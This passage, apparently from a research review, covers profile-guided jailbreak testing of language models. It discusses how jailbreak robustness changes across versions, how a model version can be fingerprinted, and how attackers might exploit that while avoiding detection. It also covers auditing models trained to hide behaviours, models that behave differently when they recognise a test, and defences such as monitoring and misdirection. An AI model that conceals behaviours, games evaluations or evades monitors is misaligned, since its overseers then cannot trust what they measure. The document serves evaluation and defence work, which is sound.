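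Earlier studies also found uneven progress. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) tested three versions of GPT-3.5. The middle version, from November 2023, resisted jailbreaks best but did worst on classification questions altered to mislead it. The next version lost some of the jailbreak resistance. Comparing only the first and last versions would have missed this, and *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) makes the same point about the security of code that models write.

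In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran 17 attacks on small versions of Llama. The average success rate fell from 36% on Llama 2 to 29% on Llama 3 and 26% on Llama 3.1. But two attacks that disguise the request became more effective, with success rates rising from 6% and 8% on Llama 2 to 21% on Llama 3.1. Chu and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at understanding disguised requests, which gives attackers more options.

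*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were generally lower for newer models. These families therefore seem to be getting more robust over the long run, but with reversals that matter to anyone using a profile of one version.

Scores are comparable over time only if the test stays the same. In the first full release of its jailbreak benchmark, the industry group MLCommons found that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in the previous release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against reading the smaller increase as a safety improvement, because the models, prompts, attacks and judges had all changed.

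### One version under different conditions

A profile can also fail without any update, because the same version behaves differently in different settings. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports results for 21 combinations of model and attack. In 18 of them, at least one of the five persona prompts made the attack more successful than in the default state. The researchers had prepared the attacks for the default state and didn't adapt them.

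This result shows that a test in the default state seldom finds the worst case, but not that the default state is unusually safe. If all six states were equally likely to have the highest success rate, one of the five personas would have it in 17.5 of the 21 combinations on average. The attack mattered too, since harmful requests sent without one failed in every state.

Whether a model reasons before it answers can matter even more. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The tests included 180 questions testing whether the model would turn down resources or power its task didn't require. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers gave the desired response 1.2 percentage points less often than the version trained only on correct answers, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, the drop was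 30.4 points. On new medical questions, this 75% version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

The gap was found in one small model that Kaplan deliberately damaged, so it may be much smaller in commercial models. But operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and a profile made in one mode may be badly wrong in the other. A stored profile should therefore record the reasoning setting and system prompt as well as the version.

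### Detecting a change

To tell whether a profile is out of date, evaluators need to know how large a change their test can detect. Kaplan calculates this from the standard error of the difference between versions. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions.

With a set of 35 harmful requests, Kaplan's study could detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was 5.5 points, from 2.72% to 8.19%. Detecting a rise of that size with 80% probability would take about 270 independent attempts on each version. A better judge would have helped little, because most of the noise came from the models' own randomness.

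An average can also miss a change that affects only some dispositions. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, Kaplan found clear shifts in two but no change in the overall score.

Item response theory, which estimates a model's ability from the difficulty of the probes it passes, can detect some of these changes. Suppose that, at its estimated ability, a model should pass four probes with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability that it passes only the two easy ones is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.40. The probability that it passes only the two hard ones is 0.0009. Both results give a score of two out of four, but the second suggests that something has interfered with the model's usual behaviour. A person-fit statistic measures how improbable a whole set of results is, given the model's estimated ability.

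*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested this by using system prompts to make models much more cautious. When the extra caution applied only to one category or only after a trigger phrase, person-fit caught at least 80% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. It caught only 35% of cases when the model was more cautious about everything, because such a model looks like an ordinary one with a higher ability. Comparing the estimated ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of these. Using both tests caught 94% to 97% of all cases, though two tests also give more false alarms than one.

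Neither test is enough if a provider replaces a model with another of the same ability. To handle this case, the researchers compared responses to 500 chosen probes with saved responses from known models, and correctly identified 13 of 14 models. This comparison measures the pattern directly, but it works only if someone saved the old responses.

Much cheaper methods can detect that something has changed, but not what. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for each token. Its method can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning by sending one token and requesting one in return. A change that small may not affect safety, so detecting one is a reason to retest the profile but doesn't prove that the profile has failed.

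### Matching a profile to a version

Anyone reusing a stored profile has to know which version of the model they have, and the name alone may not identify it. In weekly tests, Liu and colleagues saw the results for "gpt-3.5-turbo" change suddenly in February 2024. OpenAI's release notes showed that the name had switched from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Kaplan also cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

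Asking a model to identify itself is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) list 14 models that misidentified themselves when asked, several as ChatGPT. Their method sends a model eight probes and uses a classifier to compare the replies with those of known models. It identified 42 versions with over 95% accuracy.

The probes were chosen because their replies differ between versions but stay similar when the same version runs with a different system prompt or sampling settings. Several probes can identify a version together even if each one is only weakly informative.

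An attacker who knows the version can look up a stored profile or experiment on another copy of the model, by downloading it if its weights are public or using the developer's own service if they aren't. Experimenting on another copy avoids the target application's message limits and makes the attack harder for the application's owner to notice. The eight probes could therefore replace the hundreds that the attacker would otherwise need to build a profile from scratch.

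A classifier trained to identify 42 model versions can't name a 43rd, but Pasquini and colleagues also built a version of LLMmap that can recognise an unfamiliar model as new and store its signature. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes telling models apart, which LLMmap does, from detecting that a service has changed under the same model name. A small update might leave the fingerprint intact but change what the model refuses.

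The replies to LLMmap's probes depend little on the system prompt. This is LLMmap's main strength, but it also means the replies can't show whether a stored profile fits the product built on the model. A few test attacks on the product itself would show this.

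## What do profile-guided tests prove about a model's safety?

A profile-guided test that breaks a model proves that the model has a weakness. A test that fails to break the model is much weaker evidence of safety, because the profile may have been wrong. Success rates from such tests are also hard to compare between models, since each model faces different attacks.

### Average and worst-case vulnerability

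Suppose a tester has K attacks and N harmful requests, and attack a gets a harmful answer to request x with probability p(a, x). The average vulnerability is the mean over all the pairs:

average = (1 ÷ KN) × Σₐ Σₓ p(a, x).

The worst-case vulnerability assumes an attacker who knows which attack is best for each request:

worst case = (1 ÷ N) × Σₓ maxₐ p(a, x).

For any one request, the largest of the K probabilities is at least as large as their mean, so the worst case is never lower than the average. The success rate of the single best attack lies between the two. A profile that recommends one approach per model, like the one in HPM, can't do better than that rate.

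*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines the average over a probability distribution of attacks, so the result depends on the mix. Adding a useless attack to the set lowers the average but leaves the worst case unchanged. The average measures how often attacks from a particular mix succeed, which is useful for tracking a model across versions. The worst case measures how many requests a well-informed attacker could get answered, and a good profile helps an attacker get closer to that number.

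The gap can be very large. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 variants of an attack that sends requests in code. They collected one response per variant to each of 100 requests:

| Target | Average of variants | Best variant | At least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

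Maple and colleagues interpret the gap between the last two columns as a sign that different variants work on different requests. But if a model's answers vary between runs, the last column also includes successes due to chance. If every attempt on Llama had the same 2.7% chance of success, 36 attempts would produce at least one success for 63% of the requests, more than the 43% they found. An attacker who can make 36 attempts benefits in either case, but one with a profile and a single attempt can't rely on chance.

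### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

A published comparison illustrates the first condition. One attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the second had one. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

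Repetition alone is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each of 160 requests 50 times, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues had reported 88% for the best of their 17 jailbreaks on the same model, although with a different judge.

The number of attempts each attack is allowed can reverse their ranking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), an attack that rewrites requests beat a fixed template by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack had up to 25 responses and the template had one. When both had up to five, the rewriting attack lost by 50 points.

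Measurement validity can fail because of the requests or the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from Chu and colleagues' test and found that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. As for the judge, let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

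measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, the measured rate is 46%. If those rates are 90% and 30% on the second model, the measured rate is 60%. The models appear to differ by 14 percentage points, although they are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

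### Two models with a tailored test each

Tailored tests make the first condition harder to meet. Suppose three families of attack have these success rates against two models:

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average | Best family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 2% | 26% | 10% | 26% |
| Model B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Tailoring tests to each model can reveal weak points that a fixed test would miss. A fixed test with only families 1 and 2 would make A look six times safer than B, although an attacker with a good profile would succeed more than twice as often against A as against B. If a fixed test is public, developers can also train a model on it until the model passes.

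The case against tailoring is that the models are not given the same test. If the profiler gets A wrong and chooses family 1, A scores 2% and again looks much safer than B. A tailored score therefore depends on how easy the model is to profile as well as how easy it is to break.

The comparison can still be coherent if it is about the whole procedure: how often does this profiling method, with this budget, get these requests answered? Both models then face the same procedure, even though it produces different attacks. This no longer works if one model gets more attempts, or if the method also chooses the requests, because an easy request for one model could then be compared with a hard one for the other. (Adaptive tests based on item response theory can choose different probes for each model because they know the probes' difficulties, but newly written attacks have no known difficulty.)

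Even a fair comparison of this kind ranks the models against only one profiler. A better profiler might find A's weakness and reverse the order. Reporting both the fixed and tailored results is therefore more useful than reporting only one.

### The winner's score is too high

Tailoring involves picking the strategy that looks best, which inflates its measured success rate. Suppose 20 strategies each have a true success rate of 5%, and a tester tries each one 20 times. Each strategy has a 92.5% chance of succeeding at most twice, so the chance that all 20 do so is 0.925²⁰, or about 21%. There is therefore a 79% chance that at least one strategy succeeds three or more times, an apparent rate of at least 15%. On average, the best strategy succeeds 3.1 times, an apparent rate of about 16%, which is over three times its true rate.

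Fresh trials remove the inflation. If the tester tries the winning strategy another 200 times, the expected number of successes is 10, or 5%, because these trials had no influence on the choice. Running more trials in the first round reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it. With 200 trials of every strategy, the best would still appear to succeed about 8% of the time. The highest entry in a profile is inflated in the same way if the tester measures a weakness with the same responses that identified it.

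*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes the error in the winner's score from the loss from choosing the wrong option. An attacker cares only about choosing well and can use every trial for that, while an evaluator who wants to publish a rate has to hold some trials back.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured score inflation in a search for prompts that improve models' results on maths and law questions. When the same questions were used to select the best prompt and to score it, its score was too high by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method. Part of this gap arises because their reference score averages over several good prompts instead of using only the best one.

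An error of a few points can change a conclusion. When the researchers searched at random for better maths prompts, the winning prompt's score correctly showed whether it beat the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases. Using separate questions to select and score prompts raised this to 35. With a second search method, which inflated scores less, the split slightly reduced the number of correct conclusions. Splitting the questions leaves fewer for each purpose, so a tester who does this needs a larger set.

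### What finding no failure shows

If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n,

with 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of 520 prompts without a harmful output, which puts the upper limit at 0.57%, or one in 174. This is useful evidence against common failures but not against rare ones. A model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass the same test 95% of the time.

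The limit also applies only to single responses, not to requests that an attacker can repeat. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, and one of their judges, a Qwen3 model, found no successes when each request got a single response. When they collected 100 responses to each request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Even a rare failure is likely to appear at some point in 100 tries. Some of the successes may be judging errors, which are also more likely to occur across 100 responses than in one.

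The attempts in an adaptive search aren't independent, so Kaur counts the whole search, or campaign, as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. With n = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95% on the campaign's success rate, which barely narrows the range of possible rates.

A failed campaign can still be good evidence if it would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against one with acceptable risk. A failure multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by

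(1 − q₀) ÷ (1 − q₁).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. Kaur calculates that a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if q₀ is 0.85, a failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5, even though the campaign is just as successful against unsafe models. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a failed campaign will be informative.

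To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the weakness. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. This omission matters especially for profile-guided tests, because a wrong profile lowers q₁ by directing attacks at the wrong disposition, and those attacks may fail even against a model that has the weakness.

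### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 positive controls, versions of Llama 3.3 70B that were each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each behaviour into the models in two ways, using conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit it.

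An investigating model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the ten to be right. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which wrote varied texts for the target to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the target's activations were less effective, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

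How the researchers trained the target mattered about as much as which tool the investigator used. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These rates can serve as rough values of q₁. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and suppose the investigator never reports one that isn't there. A run that finds nothing lowers the probability to 33% if the model is like those in the easiest group, but only to 44% if it is like those in the hardest. Nobody knows which group a real model's flaws resemble more.

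Repeating the same audit may not help much, because the runs tend to miss the same behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but deference to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, the auditing tool, it found deference in 41 runs but animal welfare in 37. Using both methods would cover more behaviours than repeating either one.

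A profile can be wrong even when the investigator has the right evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator misread it as sycophancy, so anyone using the profile would have looked for the wrong weakness.

AuditBench doesn't provide an estimate of q₀, because wrong guesses carry no penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop in ordinary training. But a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more of them.

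### Models that recognise tests

A profile may also be wrong because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the resulting gap as

ED = P(test) − P(use),

where P is the rate of some behaviour under test-like or ordinary conditions. If a model deceives users in 5% of test conversations and 25% of ordinary ones, ED is −20 percentage points. A developer who relied on the test to claim a rate below 10% would be wrong. An overall average can't reveal the gap, because a model that is always safe in tests and never in use has the same average as one that is safe half the time in both.

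Models recognise some tests, and they don't always mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute on two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which they mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

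The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% when it didn't. But the tasks that looked most like tests might also have been the most obviously dangerous, which could explain the difference.

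Experiments that change the model's awareness avoid this problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often. But Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Evaluators therefore have to measure the gap for each model and behaviour.

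For a profile, it matters that some probes look more like tests than others. Donnelly and colleagues counted how often the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B called a prompt a test question or mentioned that someone might be evaluating the model:

| Prompts | Test question | Possible evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench | 0.5% | 14.0% |
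| SG-Bench, plain harmful requests | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| SG-Bench, with jailbreaks | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| WildChat (real user messages) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

Flip-rate tests of sycophancy often use questions like those in TruthfulQA, which this model frequently recognised as test questions. If the model holds to its answers more firmly when it recognises a test than in ordinary conversation, the profile will understate its sycophancy and steer the search away from a real weakness.

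A model's ability to recognise tests may distort jailbreak results less, because a real attack can look just like a test. If a model becomes more cautious when it is given a familiar jailbreak, it will probably do the same with real attackers. When a tester disguises a harmful request as ordinary work, the request no longer resembles known attacks, but the tester learns more about attackers who use the same disguise.

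Testers can't simply discard the responses in which the model recognised a test, because they can't reliably identify them. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a marker to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of method for predicting the marker from the model's activations, and none worked reliably.

A better approach is to send the same probes in test-like and ordinary settings and measure how the model's behaviour differs. Without this comparison, a successful attack still shows that the model can fail under test conditions, but the failure rate is less certain. A low rate is the least reliable result if the model has learned to behave well in tests.

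### A reporting standard

A useful report on a profile-guided test would include the following:

1. **The exact version.** The report should also give the system prompt, reasoning setting and temperature.
2. **A fixed set and a tailored set of attacks on the same requests.** For the fixed set, it should give the average, the best single attack and the share of requests that any attack got answered.
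3. **Equal budgets.** The tailored test's budget should include the probes that built the profile.
4. **Separate data for profiling and scoring.** The tester should freeze the profile before scoring it on new requests.
5. **The number of trials and successes.** An adaptive campaign counts as one trial, and repeated campaigns should start from nothing.
6. **The judge's error rates for each model and type of attack.** Refusals need their own count, since *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats them as an intermediate signal and not as the verdict on safety.
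7. **Results on a positive control and on a model with acceptable risk.** These give estimates of q₁ and q₀.
8. **The difference between test-like and ordinary settings.** If the tester didn't measure it, the report should limit its claims to the conditions of the test.

For example, a tester with 400 requests could build a profile from 200 of them, using 2,000 queries, and keep the other 200 for scoring. Twenty tailored attempts at each scoring request would bring the total to 6,000 queries. To match that total, the fixed set should get 30 attempts at each of the same 200 requests. If the tailored attacks got 60 requests answered and the fixed set 50, the difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to 14 points if the two results were treated as independent. Comparing the results request by request could narrow the interval,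 but the tester would probably still need more requests to show that the profile had helped.

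## What can defenders do with profiles, and against them?

A developer can use a profile of its own model to find the weakest points, fix them and test again. It can also make profiling harder for outsiders by watching for probes, updating its filters often, and misleading automated searches.

The worst entry in a profile usually looks worse than it really is because of chance, so it tends to improve on a retest even if nobody repairs anything. To see whether a repair worked, the developer can send the same new attacks to both the old and the repaired version. The retest should also cover the other categories and some harmless requests, because a repair can create a new weakness or make the model refuse too much.

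### Borrowing a defence from a similar model

A company with a hundred configurations can't easily design a defence for each one. Helm and colleagues mapped models so that those that respond alike are close together, then tested whether neighbours can share a defence. The defence was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before every prompt. For each of 23 models, they tried 220 examples on 99 attacks and kept the example with the lowest attack success rate. They then gave these examples to other models.

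For 30 models, a defence from the nearest model on the map could be compared with one from a model by the same provider. With the keyword judge, the nearest model's defence lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points and the same-provider defence lowered it by 28.6, a difference of 4.1 points. With a language model as the judge, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, a difference of only 0.9.

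Choosing by provider already gives 87% to 96% of the benefit. Under the keyword judge, random examples did about as well as examples from the same provider. Borrowing from three representative models gave 93% of the benefit of borrowing from all 23 under one judge, and 99% under the other. Using only three models could save a lot of work, but the result is less impressive when a random example works nearly as well. Among 100 configurations of a single model, borrowing from the nearest one instead of a random one added just one point.

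The defence also sharply reduced the share of harmless prompts that the models answered, from 73% to 41% by the keyword judge and from 68% to 47% by the judge model. The success rate of new attacks fell by about as much, within two points in either direction. The example made the models more reluctant to answer in general, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from a jailbreak dataset, so the loss of harmless answers may be smaller for everyday requests. That loss didn't depend noticeably on how the researchers chose the defence, so a better map wouldn't prevent it.

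### Training a model to ignore pressure

Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without irrelevant pressure or framing. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Collect plain prompts that the model already handles well.
2. Record the model's own responses to them.
3. Add something irrelevant to each prompt, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer or a jailbreak.
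4. Train the model to give the recorded response to the altered prompt.

Nobody has to write ideal responses, and the developer can generate new ones whenever its policy changes. A second version compares activations instead of responses. It minimises the average of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ those of the original model. The average covers every layer, but only the words at the end that both prompts share.

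*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* tested both versions on five Google models. The table shows results for two of them with the first version, using separate training runs for sycophancy and jailbreaks:

| | Gemma 3 27B before | After | Gemini 2.5 Flash before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the user's wrong answer | 67.8% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| Attack success, ClearHarm | 76.4% | 11.0% | 67.8% | 2.9% |
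| Attack success, WildguardTest | 55.5% | 18.4% | 47.2% | 8.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 93.0% | 93.0% | 89.5% | 77.9% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 97.1% | 89.4% | 98.1% | 73.1% |

The effect is very large on jailbreaks and moderate on sycophancy. Over-refusal rose sharply in Gemini but much less in Gemma. The over-refusal test sets each contain only about 100 harmless requests, which deliberately resemble harmful ones. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training would reduce over-refusal, but they didn't test this.

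The activation version worked about as well against sycophancy, but much less well against jailbreaks. It lowered the attack success rate against Gemini on ClearHarm only to 52.2%, but the model still answered 95.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests.

Blocking one jailbreak's wording leaves the disposition behind it in place, so an adaptive search can move on to a variant. Consistency training acts on the disposition by penalising any difference between the model's responses with and without pressure. A flip rate measures much the same difference. If training removed that difference for every kind of pressure, there would be nothing left to record in a profile, and a searcher would have no reason to prefer one approach to another.

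In practice, training only partly achieves this. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four kinds of consistency training on two small models. The training added a user's suggested answer before multiple-choice questions. All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less, but they reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much, so the models had not learned to judge when the user was right.

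This is defensible when the user gives no evidence, as here. But users often know something the model doesn't, and a flip rate that counts only correct first answers would make the change look like a pure improvement. A developer therefore also needs to measure how often the model accepts a correct suggestion after a wrong answer.

The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Every method removed at least 80% of the harmful influence when the suggestion came first, as in training, but two of the methods removed only 14% to 28% when it came after the answer options. Training with suggestions in several places might help, though Gupta and colleagues found that it changed where the protection worked.

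They also looked at a small group of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry the suggestion to the answer. Resetting these heads corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. So training weakened the influence of the suggestion but left the mechanism in use. A new profile could still detect what remains of the disposition.

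### Spotting someone who is building a profile

A filter that checks one message at a time can't do much about harmless probes. Some are trivia questions followed by a mild objection, and blocking those would block many ordinary users. The pattern of requests, such as the same question asked many times with small changes, is more likely to reveal a profiler, but a monitor has to store earlier messages to detect it.

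To be useful, a monitor must remember at least one conversation. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a system that scores each message for risk and checks whether the scores rise from turn to turn. It caught all the scripted conversations in which a user slowly escalated towards a harmful request, but also flagged 7% to 8% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with an 8% false-alarm rate would raise about 80 false alarms for each real attack. This monitor could also miss a series of harmless probes, because they need not escalate.

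A monitor that covers a whole account can look for repetition. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends searching logs for sequences of nearly identical prompts and for users who repeatedly stop just short of a usage limit. Similar methods exist for image classifiers, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that they can flag harmless series of similar images, such as stills from a security camera. A language model's monitor could likewise flag a company that sends thousands of customer emails through one template.

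Another of these image methods flags accounts that send many inputs near the classifier's decision boundary. A version for language models would look for accounts that send many requests the model might either answer or refuse. An adaptive test would produce such requests, because it selects probes that the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. But nurses and security analysts also send many borderline requests in their ordinary work.

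Attackers can also switch accounts, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that compares requests across accounts (*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, 2026). It scores how suspicious each request is and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

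The monitor is designed to catch cyberattacks split into innocent-looking tasks. In tests on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. To catch 85%, the new monitor had to disrupt 4.3% of harmless conversations and the ordinary one 9.0%. The new monitor's advantage was smaller with more harmless traffic, and real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations per attack.

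The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same attack in different sessions. It should therefore help against an adaptive search, which sends many variants. It may not help against the probing that comes first, since it triggers a review only when suspicion scores accumulate, and harmless probes would score close to zero.

Wider monitoring also intrudes more on users' privacy. A monitor of this kind has to keep people's conversations and show extracts from several users to another model. Jin's system can link attackers who change identity by comparing what they write. Its top-ranked match among 30 attack campaigns was correct 56.7% of the time. The same technique could connect an honest person's work and private accounts. A provider could limit the damage by keeping only suspicious requests, deleting them quickly and restricting who may read them.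 But keeping only suspicious requests would discard the harmless messages that would show someone building a profile.

### Misleading the search

When a monitor flags a suspected attack, the system usually refuses. Even an unexplained refusal reveals that the attempt failed, and an automated search uses this to choose its next attempt. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) proposes instead giving a harmless reply that makes the attack look successful.

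The idea exploits the attacker's dependence on a judge. Suppose the attacker's judge marks some responses as successes, a share η of these are real, and the attacker has time to check K of them. The chance of finding at least one real success is then at most

1 − (1 − η)ᴷ.

If half of the responses marked as successes are real and the attacker checks five, the chance of finding at least one real success is 97%. If fake successes reduce the real share to 1%, the chance falls to 5%. More attempts don't help the attacker if the proportion of fake successes stays the same.

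Soosahabi and Namsani tested this with 50 harmful requests on two weakly protected models. GPTFuzz, an automated attack, succeeded on 20% of requests when the defence refused, and on 0% to 2% when it misled. PAIR's success rate fell from 10% to 0%, and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 6% and 16% to 0%. GPTFuzz also stopped after about 7 attempts on average instead of about 36, because it mistook a fake success for a real one. These results are strong, but zero successes in 50 runs is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 5.8%. An attacker with a better judge would also be harder to fool.

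When a search keeps a profile, fake successes enter the update rule as real ones and make useless approaches look good, so later attempts go to the wrong places too. The drawback is that a false alarm can mislead an honest user, who could rephrase the question after a refusal but may believe a deliberately misleading answer. Soosahabi and Namsani didn't test the effect on ordinary users, and they suggest that the method suits automated systems better than chatbots.

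Jin sends suspicious requests to a decoy model instead of the real one. The better of two decoys agreed with the real model on 92.9% of harmless requests, so attackers might not notice the switch and would then profile the wrong model. Honest users might not notice either, and the system at first diverted 30% of legitimate security research. Further training reduced that to 3.3%.

### Keeping detectors up to date

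Developers can retrain a separate jailbreak detector much more often than the model it protects. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of retraining, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. When a detector was trained only on the first month's data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

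They then retrained the detector every week on the new requests, using its own predictions as labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, the same as when they retrained it with correct labels from people. If one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the retrained detector would raise about one false alarm for each jailbreak it caught.

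Training the detector on its own verdicts works only while attacks change slowly. If it starts with too little labelled data, it also learns from its own wrong verdicts. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the detector couldn't reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when people supplied the labels.

The first detector also did badly on attacks unlike the known ones. It caught only 10% of the successful prompts from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG, both automated attack methods. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that starts from harmful responses. When the model gives a harmful response, this detector separates the possible jailbreak from the request inside it and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. If the jailbreak produces at least five kinds of harm, the detector counts it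 as real. This method caught 51% of the same AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts, but it had a false-alarm rate of about 1% and caught attacks only after the model had responded.

Retraining would probably work less well against profile-guided attacks than the 0.3% figure suggests. The data contain single messages that people wrote to work with any request, and the study assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. A profile-guided search generates new attacks for one target and may be more like AutoDAN and GCG. Frequent retraining could still help, because an outsider's profile covers the filters as well as the model, and each new detector may make part of that profile out of date.

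### Identifying the model behind an attack

When another model carries out an attack, defenders can also use fingerprinting to identify it. They can't question that model directly and see only what it does to their systems, so Pasquini and colleagues use honeypots, decoy services set up to attract attackers. To reach fake credentials, the attacking agent has to name its model or write something, such as a record of a planned change. A classifier compares its writing with samples from known models.

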